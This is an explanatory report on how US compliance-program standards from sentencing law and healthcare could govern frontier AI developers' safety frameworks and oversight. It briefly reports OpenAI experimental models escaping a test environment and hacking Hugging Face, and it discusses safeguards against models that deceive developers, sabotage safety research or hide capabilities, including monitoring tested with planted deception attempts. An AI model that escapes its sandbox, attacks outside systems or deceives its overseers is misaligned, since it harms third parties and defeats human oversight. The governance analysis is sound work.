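# Applying the US Government's Elements of an Effective Compliance Program to Frontier AI Developers

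## What the government means by an effective compliance program

A compliance program is the people, rules and checks a company uses to try to prevent, find and correct its own violations of the law. The US government has had a standard description of an effective program since 1991. It calls for written standards, a senior person in charge, training, a way for staff to report problems, audits, discipline, and a proper response when something goes wrong. Federal judges consult the description when they fine a company, and prosecutors consult it when they decide whether to charge one. The health department's inspector general has turned it into advice for hospitals, laboratories and hospices.

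Healthcare companies have long experience with the list of elements because Medicare and other federal programs pay many of their bills and lose money to false ones. AI companies are new to it, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026) dates only from 3 December 2026. It covers how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI.

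### From a rule about fines to a list of duties

Under federal criminal law, an organization is generally liable for the crimes of its agents. A company can be guilty because of one employee's crime, even if it has good compliance policies. A court can't imprison a company, so the sentence is mostly monetary payments and probation. When Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, a Senate committee complained in a report of fines so small that offenders could write them off as a cost of doing business. The Act created the US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judiciary, to write sentencing guidelines for judges.

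Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), three members of the Commission's staff, describe what happened next in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. A first draft in 1986 offered two ways to set a company's fine, one based on the company's culpability and ability to pay, the other on the harm done and the likelihood of detection. The idea that a compliance program might reduce the fine came up later, at hearings that followed a 1988 staff paper. The Commission liked the idea, included it in its 1989 and 1990 drafts, and put the finished rules into force on 1 November 1991 as Chapter Eight of the Guidelines Manual. A program would reduce the fine without excusing the crime, and the Commission hoped this would give companies a strong financial reason to police themselves.

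At first the criteria for a good program were in the commentary. Congress ordered a review in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the corporate accounting law passed after Enron collapsed. In 2004 the Commission moved the criteria into their own guideline, §8B2.1. It also required training for any company that wanted the credit, specified what the board must oversee, and added that the company must promote a culture of ethical conduct.

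The current text is in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). It defines a compliance and ethics program as one "designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct", a definition that will matter when the subject turns to AI. The minimum requirements are seven:

1. The company sets standards and procedures.
2. The board understands and oversees the program, a senior executive carries overall responsibility for it, and whoever runs it from day to day has adequate resources and direct access to the board.
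3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. It trains everyone from the board down.
5. It monitors and audits, evaluates the program from time to time, and runs a system through which staff can report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
6. It backs the program with incentives and discipline.
7. After a crime it responds appropriately and acts to prevent another.

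Another subsection requires the company to assess its risk of crime periodically and to adjust all seven elements to what it finds. A program is effective if the company designed, implemented and enforced it reasonably, so that it generally works. A single failure does not show that it is ineffective. The requirements also depend on the company's size. A small firm may train people in staff meetings and monitor them by walking around, while a large one needs formal systems. A company that ignores accepted practice in its industry, or the standards in an applicable regulation, weakens its claim to have an effective program.

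### The seven elements in healthcare

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services polices fraud against federal health programs. In 1998 it issued compliance guidance for hospitals, which Grilli and colleagues report was modeled on the sentencing criteria. The seven elements that OIG uses today date back to that document, according to Greenberg Traurig's *HHS Office of Inspector General Issues New General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). OIG then issued versions for other health care businesses, including home health agencies, laboratories, billing companies, equipment suppliers and hospices. On 6 November 2023, it published a single General Compliance Program Guidance for anyone in the field, according to Hooper Lundy's *HHS OIG Releases New Compliance Guidance for Healthcare Providers* (2023).

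Its seven elements, as a summary on JD Supra words them, appear below, each with an invented but ordinary example.

1. Written policies and procedures. A hospital forbids its coders to bill for any service that the patient's chart does not document.
2. Compliance leadership and oversight. A nursing home chain appoints a compliance officer who reports to the board and can go to it without asking the chief executive first.
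3. Training and education. Before a laboratory lets new billing clerks submit claims, it teaches them which tests Medicare covers and what a doctor's order must contain.
4. Effective lines of communication. A nurse who notices charges for visits that never took place can ring a hotline without giving her name.
5. Enforcing standards. A hospice dismisses a manager who pressed staff to enroll patients who were not terminally ill.
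6. Risk assessment, auditing and monitoring. An auditor draws a random sample of last quarter's claims, compares each with the medical record and calculates an error rate.
7. Responding to offenses and developing corrective action. A radiology practice discovers that it billed Medicare twice for the same scans, repays the money, repairs the software and looks for other claims with the same fault.

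The two lists of seven elements differ slightly. OIG makes the hotline a separate element, while the sentencing guideline combines it with auditing. OIG pairs risk assessment with auditing, while the guideline applies it to all seven elements. The guideline also has a separate element for keeping people with bad records out of positions of authority, which OIG's list does not. These differences are small for most purposes, and a program built to satisfy one list would meet most of the other's requirements.

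The web page for HHS OIG's *General Compliance Program Guidance* says that the document is voluntary and binds no one, and that the word "should" in it indicates advice. Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) notes that OIG repeats a disclaimer from its earlier guidance that the document is not a model compliance program and that one size will not fit all. A hospital can ignore the guidance's seven elements without breaking any law, but it gives up goodwill. Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance* notes that OIG often looks favorably on efforts to comply when an inadvertent violation comes to light.

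### What the credit is worth

Under the sentencing guidelines, an effective compliance program can reduce a company's fine. The judge begins with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company. Involvement by management, a history of similar misconduct, violation of a court order and obstruction of justice add points. An effective compliance program subtracts 3 points. Reporting the crime promptly, before any threat of exposure, subtracts 5 if the company also cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. The judge multiplies the base fine by each to get the range within which to set the fine.

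Suppose that the base fine is $10 million.

| Circumstances | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10–20 million |
| Effective program | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4–8 million |
| Prompt self-report with full cooperation, no program credit | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| Senior executive took part, 5,000 or more employees, no credits | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2.00 to 4.00 | $20–40 million |

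The program credit therefore cuts the fine by 60 percent. Self-reporting can cut it by much more, and a company that earns the full credit for self-reporting gains little from the program credit, because the multipliers stop falling once the score reaches zero. If the score is below zero, the judge may choose a lower fine, but only within the same range.

A company also loses the program credit altogether if it unreasonably delays telling the authorities about an offense after learning of it. It ordinarily loses the credit, too, if a senior executive or a person responsible for the compliance program took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully blind to it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission allows an exception if the person who runs the program reports directly to the board or a board committee, the program caught the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company reported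 it promptly, and nobody running the program was involved. The exception favors companies whose compliance officer can reach the board without going through the chief executive. This would matter a great deal at an AI company, where senior executives are likely to personally decide whether to release a major model.

### Eleven companies in thirty years

Very few organizations have received the credit. Grilli and colleagues found that federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 and gave 11 of them the reduction for an effective program. Judges applied the fine rules to only 2,421 of the organizations, because the rules leave out several kinds of offense, including environmental crimes, and courts do not apply them to companies that clearly cannot pay. That smaller group is the fairer denominator, and the 11 are still less than half of one percent of it.

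The main reason is that 89.6 percent of the sentenced organizations had no compliance program of any kind. Only 398 had one. Most of the sentenced organizations were small businesses, with 70.4 percent employing fewer than 50 people, and the median fine was $100,000. The figures are therefore a limited guide to how a hospital chain or a large AI developer would fare.

Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective program may contribute to a company's prosecution. That may be so, but the figures would also fit if good programs prevented no more crime than bad ones and only persuaded prosecutors to settle before a case reached a judge. Data on convicted companies cannot distinguish between these explanations because they exclude companies that stayed out of court. The data also give reason to doubt that having a program proves its worth. The share of offenders with a program stayed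 below 20 percent every year until fiscal year 2018, but it was 58 percent in fiscal year 2021.

### The three questions prosecutors ask

If compliance programs help companies, then, they mostly help before sentencing. In 1999 Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors to weigh the existence and adequacy of a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge the company. The Justice Department's Criminal Division first published detailed instructions for that judgment in 2017 and last updated them on 23 September 2024 (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is organized around three "fundamental questions". Is the program well designed? Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, meaning that the program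 has the resources and power to function? Does it work in practice?

A hospital hotline shows why prosecutors need all three questions. The hotline may be well designed, with a free number, anonymity and posters in every corridor. But if the only person who reads the reports is a junior lawyer with no authority to open an investigation, the hospital fails on the second question. If she has all the authority she needs and the log still shows only two calls in five years from a staff of 9,000, a prosecutor will want to know why. A company can answer the first question with documents, but to answer the other two it needs to show budgets, reporting lines and a record of what people did when a case came up.

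The answers affect the penalty in a settlement as well as the decision to charge. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Department-Wide Message to the White Collar Bar* (2026) describes a department-wide policy of March 2026 under which prosecutors weigh the program's effectiveness when setting the penalty, even for a company that didn't report its own misconduct but cooperated or put things right to some degree.

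### The tools behind the advice in healthcare

Healthcare companies can face criminal charges, but much of the legal pressure on them is civil. A company that violates the False Claims Act, the federal law against submitting false claims for government money, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A hospital that submits thousands of bills can therefore owe a ruinous amount even if each false claim is small.

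In a qui tam suit, a private person, often an employee, sues under the Act on the government's behalf and receives a share of whatever the government recovers. The government therefore does not have to discover the fraud itself. A billing clerk whose supervisor dismisses her concerns about fraud can file such a suit, which gives the supervisor a reason to take her concerns seriously.

The most severe tool is exclusion, by which OIG bars a company from receiving payment from federal health programs. A provider that depends on Medicare patients may not survive exclusion, so companies that settle fraud allegations commonly accept a corporate integrity agreement to avoid it. This is a contract with OIG, usually for five years, under which the company runs a compliance program that OIG supervises. The company also hires an outside firm, called the independent review organization, to test its compliance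 and report the results. The agreement makes much of the voluntary list a contractual duty.

### Carrying the list over to AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Several laws define the category by the amount of computing power used in training. A safety framework is the developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for them and which safeguards it will add if the tests find them. In OIG's terms, a safety framework belongs to the first of the seven elements, written policies, and does not by itself supply the other six.

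The Justice Department's memo of December 2026, which calls advanced AI "Super Intelligence", subjects AI companies to the same kind of scrutiny as other companies. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may give credit to a program that devotes proper attention to AI risks even if it fails to prevent misconduct, but will not accept technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" as sufficient proof that a program is effective. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors are also to consider whether a company can give a reliable account of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around an AI system, and of what the system itself did.

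The memo's scope is narrow, however. Smalley notes that the department creates no new legal obligations, says it does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI, and accepts that unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for crimes under existing law. A developer that released a model after careless testing for dangerous capabilities might violate its own safety framework without committing a federal crime, and a compliance program designed only "to prevent and detect criminal conduct" would not need to detect that violation.

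Billing fraud is also unusually easy to check. Medicare publishes rules on what it pays for, each claim has a patient chart behind it, and an auditor who compares the two can express the error in dollars. There is no comparable record for checking a judgment that a new AI model is safe enough to release. Experts may disagree, the harm may lie in the future, and the company may have written the standard itself. But in both industries the company holds most of the evidence, employees tend to see trouble before outsiders do, and the people who raise it may be standing in the way of revenue. The seven elements were designed for those conditions, though it is an open question whether a structure built against billing fraud can govern safety decisions at an AI company.

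## Writing the standards and training staff in them

A compliance program needs rules to enforce, and for a healthcare company most of them already exist. A clinic billing Medicare for an established patient's office visit chooses among five codes. One of them, 99214, requires medical decisions of moderate complexity or at least 30 minutes of the clinician's time that day. The clinic can't change those requirements, so its own policies cover how staff follow them: who picks the code, who checks it, and what the chart has to show.

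A frontier AI developer writes most of its own safety rules in its safety framework, including which test results should cause alarm. Several laws now require large developers to have such a framework but leave most of its content to them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said of California's law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

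OIG's 2023 general guidance added advice on quality of care and patient safety, which many providers had kept separate from compliance. These are closer than billing to what an AI developer has to manage. No billing code specifies how many falls are too many in a nursing home, so the home has to decide what to count and what number should cause concern. A developer similarly has to decide how high a model can score on a test of bioweapons knowledge and still be released. But nursing homes answer to outside inspectors and have decades of falls to learn from, while nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to set a threshold.

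### How a company's own text becomes binding

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, summarized these laws in a guide it last updated in July 2026. The laws apply to companies based on the computing power used to train a model, measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

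| Law | Whom it covers | What the company must write | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | A public framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | The same, with a more detailed framework | In force from 1 January 2027 |
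| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions above and below | Under the Code, a framework for the European AI Office and a report on each model before it reaches the EU market | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

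The state laws concern catastrophes, which they define as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. They cover catastrophes caused by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by certain crimes that an AI system commits on its own (such as cyberattacks and extortion), and by loss of control over the system. A framework has to describe how the developer assesses these risks, how it works with outside parties, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

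The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other adequate means that it complies. Signatories must write a framework explaining how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and who inside the company is responsible for it, then implement the framework and keep it up to date. The public sees less than in California, because signatories have to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

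The state laws make it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. A developer that promises 40 hours of testing by outside biologists violates its framework if it stops at 30, but a court could enforce almost nothing in a promise of "appropriate expert testing." The EU Code leaves somewhat less room for vagueness because a signatory has to justify to a regulator why it considers each model's risk acceptable. New York's demand for more detail may also help.

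The company can also change its framework. California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but not to get anyone's permission. A company that expects to fall short of its own standard at an upcoming launch can therefore lower the standard openly and stay within the law. Having to publish its reasons is still a real constraint, because journalists, employees and competitors will read them.

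OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A month earlier, OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### The White House accord

At the federal level the rules are promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

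1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
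3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that run the controls, receives their reports and those of both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

Most of what the accord covers is also in the seven elements, including policies, oversight, auditing and correction. But its four commitments don't include training, a hotline or discipline. A developer could keep all four and still give junior engineers no safe way to report that a test result had gone missing.

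The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to:

| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
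| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for the controls into effect inside the company | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The sequence is odd because the auditor arrives a month before the company must have minimum standards to be audited against. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the controls are meant to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", which nobody has yet defined, and that the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet all the dates.

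Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the government announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". He also called it "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson calling it "a statement of principles". The signatories did write that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

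It is therefore uncertain how much the accord adds. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to, and quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". However, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

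The accord could gain some legal weight indirectly, because under the sentencing guidelines, failing to follow accepted industry practice counts against a company. If six leading companies all have an outside auditor and a board committee on model safety by February, a prosecutor may well ask a seventh why it has neither. But the accord would carry this weight only where the company had committed a crime.

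### What the developers have written so far

In January, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can start from the frameworks they have already published. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two, and it matters which one a promise appears in.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained how it divides its commitments between two documents. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. The framework sorts models into tiers according to what they can do in cyber offense, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and in sabotage and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, remains voluntary and sets out what the company believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond legal requirements. Anthropic is candid about this arrangement, but it lets the company put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, which SB 53's duty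 to follow the framework doesn't cover. Anthropic could still get into trouble for misleading people about whether it keeps those promises.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in the four categories that the EU Code lists (cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control). It also committed to giving the model a tier from one to three in each category, with safeguards to match. The commitment is easy to test, because an outsider can check that the report accompanying a new model gives four tiers.

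Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6, which it previewed in June and released in full in July, or for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, but that would be a weak defense, because SB 53 requires a developer to summarize, in the public report on each model, the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework.

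In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused some internal work on the model until the company had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). A written threshold can therefore lead an AI company to pause work, at least when the company agrees that the model has crossed it.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework centers on "critical capability levels", which describe in words what a model could help someone do. It is harder for an outsider to check whether a model meets one of these descriptions than to check whether a tier is missing, because Google has to judge whether a set of test results meets the description. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same difficulty in choosing the right tier.

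All three companies can rewrite their frameworks, and Google and OpenAI have also included grounds for relaxing them. Google's February 2025 version made its adoption of the measures depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful company that falls behind may have less influence on how the technology develops. But they would be strange in healthcare, where a clinic can't bill 20 minutes as 30 even if its competitors do.

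### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of whether a developer had broken its own rules came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and wrote in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework.

The framework attached special safeguards to that level to guard against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the group had misread the framework, although the company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only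 when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had clarified this in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had shown no such autonomy in tests and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

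OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but assumed that it did. It had no definitive test for autonomy either, but there it accepted the more convenient answer. The substitute tests may have been good enough to justify this. But a company that finds an ambiguity in its own rule while launching a model the rule covers, and resolves it in favor of the launch, will struggle to persuade anyone that the rule governed the decision. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* complains that companies are "also writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against", and in this case OpenAI also interpreted and applied the standard it had written.

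No public finding has confirmed or refuted the allegation. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models used at large scale inside the company.

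Then, in November, the state sued OpenAI over the attack, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its front page lists California's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, but not SB 53. A developer's written promises may therefore count against it even where no AI law makes them binding, because a prosecutor can call it deception if the developer tells the public that it follows a policy and doesn't.

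### Turning a sentence into a control

Much of the trouble over GPT-5.3-Codex came from a sentence that people could read in two ways. A compliance officer would fix such a sentence by turning it into a control, a specific check that a specific person carries out. An invented but typical sentence of this kind is "We will apply appropriate safeguards to models with advanced cyber capabilities before wide deployment."

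Two honest engineers could disagree about almost every word of this wording. One might think "wide deployment" begins with the first paying customer, while the other thinks it begins when 2,000 colleagues get access. Here is one way to settle it, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | The control |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model scores 60 percent or more on the company's named set of hacking tests, or the testing team can't rule out that it would with better tools. |
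| Owner | The head of safeguards, or a named deputy. Neither reports to the person responsible for the launch date. |
| Action | The owner switches on monitoring of everything the model does with outside tools, and confirms that the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 planted attempts at deception. |
| Deadline | Five working days after the test result, and in any case before more than 50 employees or any customer can use the model. |
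| Evidence | The dated test result, the monitor's score, the owner's signed decision and the log of who had access and when. |
| Exceptions | Only the board's safety committee can grant one, in writing and in advance. |

An auditor who knows little about AI could check much of this. For every model that crossed 60 percent in the past year, she compares the date the owner signed with the date the fifty-first employee got access. If access came first, the control failed. She also looks for models that scored 58 or 59 percent and asks whether anyone reran the test until the score fell below 60.

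The trigger also settles in advance what happens if the team can't tell whether the model is dangerous enough to require the safeguards: the team must apply them. OpenAI would have had much less to argue about in February if it had had a similar rule for autonomy.

Precise standards can become outdated quickly because models improve. A set of tests that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this spring may be useless by autumn, when every model passes it. Staff may also concentrate on meeting the required score and forget the danger behind it. A developer can reduce these problems by putting the duty, the owner and the exceptions in its public framework and keeping the tests and scores in an internal standard that it revises more often. It would need to record the date and reason for each revision, and to forbid any revision for a model already in testing. A company could still follow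 such a control perfectly with a threshold set far too high. Finding that out requires an adequacy review, an assessment of whether the procedures would keep the risk acceptably low if everyone followed them.

### Training

OIG expects a healthcare company to train its board members, officers, employees and contractors at least once a year, and to give further training to people whose jobs carry particular risks, such as medical billing coders. In its 1998 guidance, it advised hospitals to make attendance a condition of employment.

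There is little good evidence that training changes conduct. Companies can easily count completions, and a 98 percent completion rate looks reassuring in a board report, but it shows only that people sat through the course or clicked to the end. Comparing companies doesn't help much, because those that train seriously tend to audit and discipline seriously too, which makes the effect of training hard to isolate. Federal prosecutors' 2024 instructions for evaluating compliance programs include the question of whether the company has examined how training affects employees' behavior.

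A company could test fairly cheaply whether its training works. A hospital might train a randomly chosen half of its coders in January and the other half in June, then compare the two groups' error rates in April. An AI developer could train half of its testing teams first, plant an ambiguous result, such as a model that passes a dangerous-capability test on one run in five, and see whether the trained teams are more likely to report it.

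Such training would need to reach people beyond the safety department. Researchers who start training runs need to know which results oblige them to stop. Engineers who connect a model to the internet or give it passwords need to know what approval they must have first. Contractors who run tests need to know whom to call outside working hours, and product managers need to know that a launch date does not override a trigger. Telling any of them just to "follow the framework" is hardly better than the bare "follow the law" that the Justice Department's December memo rejects.

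Executives and directors also need the training, because they can grant exceptions and press for speed. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives called for faster testing of models. If that is right, more staff training would have made little difference.

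## Appointing a compliance officer and a board committee

When executives themselves press for speed, someone has to be able to tell the board without losing their job. In healthcare, that person is the compliance officer. OIG's 2023 guidance specifies the officer's place in the company, and most of its conditions are meant to keep people with a stake in the outcome from softening or hiding bad news.

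### OIG's conditions

The officer should report either to the chief executive, with direct, independent access to the board, or straight to the board. Access to the board matters because the chief executive may be part of the problem or may want to put off hearing about it until the quarter closes. OIG advises boards to meet with the officer at least four times a year and to reserve part of every meeting for a session without management. Holding these private sessions routinely avoids alerting executives that something is wrong, as a special session would.

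The compliance officer should neither lead nor report to the legal or finance department, and should not give legal or financial advice. A chief financial officer is responsible for revenue, and a compliance finding often requires a hospital to repay some of it. The compliance officer should also have no part in patient care, medical coding or billing, because she would be auditing her own work. Whenever possible, compliance should be her only job.

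The compliance officer also needs enough seniority to deal with other executives as an equal. A head of surgery can ignore an email from a mid-level manager more easily than one from a colleague on the executive committee. She needs money, staff, and the authority to read any relevant record and interview anyone. The board should make sure that she can bring it bad news without suffering for it. *Practical Guidance for Health Care Governing Boards on Compliance Oversight* (Matos, Heimer and colleagues, 2015) suggests checking whether a board committee has a say in her pay, since a chief executive who sets her bonus alone can easily punish her.

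OIG also recommends an internal compliance committee, separate from any board committee. The compliance officer chairs it, and department heads sit on it and help her with risk assessments, policies and training. OIG warns that committee members sometimes believe they are there to supervise the officer, which is the board's job.

### The case for the general counsel

Many companies put compliance under the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. One sensible reason is attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep confidential conversations with its lawyers about legal advice out of court. Suppose a manager admits to an investigator that she changed billing codes. If the investigator works for the general counsel, the company has a better chance of keeping that conversation from a plaintiff. The company may therefore investigate more thoroughly, and people may speak more freely.

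The other reason is that the general counsel usually already has influence with the chief executive, while a newly independent compliance officer may lose every argument alone. The compliance software company NAVEX quotes a general counsel who had thought their role was "to protect the CCO", the chief compliance officer, when the officer had to give the board unwelcome news.

OIG replies that the two jobs conflict. A lawyer defends the company, while a compliance officer looks for its violations and makes sure it corrects and reports them. Privilege can encourage candor, but it can also be used to conceal information. According to *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, from the consultancy Strategic Management Services, OIG and the Justice Department have often encountered lawyers who tried to use privilege to avoid full disclosure. Under the standard corporate integrity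 agreement, the compliance officer therefore may not be, or be subordinate to, the general counsel or chief financial officer.

OIG has the stronger argument about privilege. Privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not the underlying facts, and an independent compliance officer can still bring in counsel when an investigation raises a legal question. Matos and colleagues expect the compliance officer and counsel to work together. Where a company can't afford to separate the jobs, they recommend that the person holding both have a way to report to the board in each role.

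OIG's guidance is weaker on the compliance officer's influence, because a company can give her an independent title and still ignore her. NAVEX notes that the Justice Department, whose guidance covers every industry, tells prosecutors to consider the officer's autonomy but doesn't expressly require her to be separate from the legal department.

Legal privilege could obstruct oversight more at an AI developer than at a hospital. A hospital's auditor can still check the patient charts when lawyers have marked other documents confidential. But if a developer's general counsel commissions the only test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and marks the resulting memo privileged, the outside auditor and the regulator may each have to challenge that claim to see the memo.

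### How far healthcare companies follow the advice

In SAI360's *2025 Healthcare Compliance Benchmark Report* (2025), an annual survey by a compliance software company and Strategic Management Services, 48 percent of respondents said that their compliance officer met the central condition of reporting to the chief executive, while 19 percent said that the officer reported to legal counsel. Forty-five percent counted the officer among the top executives. A third said that the officer took an active part in business strategy meetings, and 30 percent said that the officer helped only after others had made the decisions.

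One-third of the compliance offices had a single employee, sometimes part-time. One employee may be enough for a small clinic, and 43 percent of respondents worked for organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. But two-thirds expected no change in staff or budget, even though most said their responsibilities had grown.

The figures are rough. The report's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who answer a survey about compliance probably take it more seriously than those who don't. Trends are even less certain. The share of officers under legal counsel was 15 percent in the 2023 edition, and the share who were among the top executives was 40 percent in SAI360's *2024 Healthcare Compliance Benchmark Report* (2024). Both appear to have risen, but the mix of respondents also changed, with hospitals falling from an average of 60 percent in earlier years to about 25 percent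 in 2025. The newest edition appeared in 2026, and SAI360's *2026 Healthcare Compliance Benchmark Webinar* (2026) describes reporting through legal as "still common".

A formal reporting line to the board can also make a company's compliance program look stronger than it is. Gerry Zack, a former head of the Health Care Compliance Association, says in *The $5B Test* (Treharne 2026) that an unimpaired line to the board is still uncommon, because the legal department often controls the officer's budget and hiring. An officer in that position can report freely to the board but may lack the staff to find out what it needs to know.

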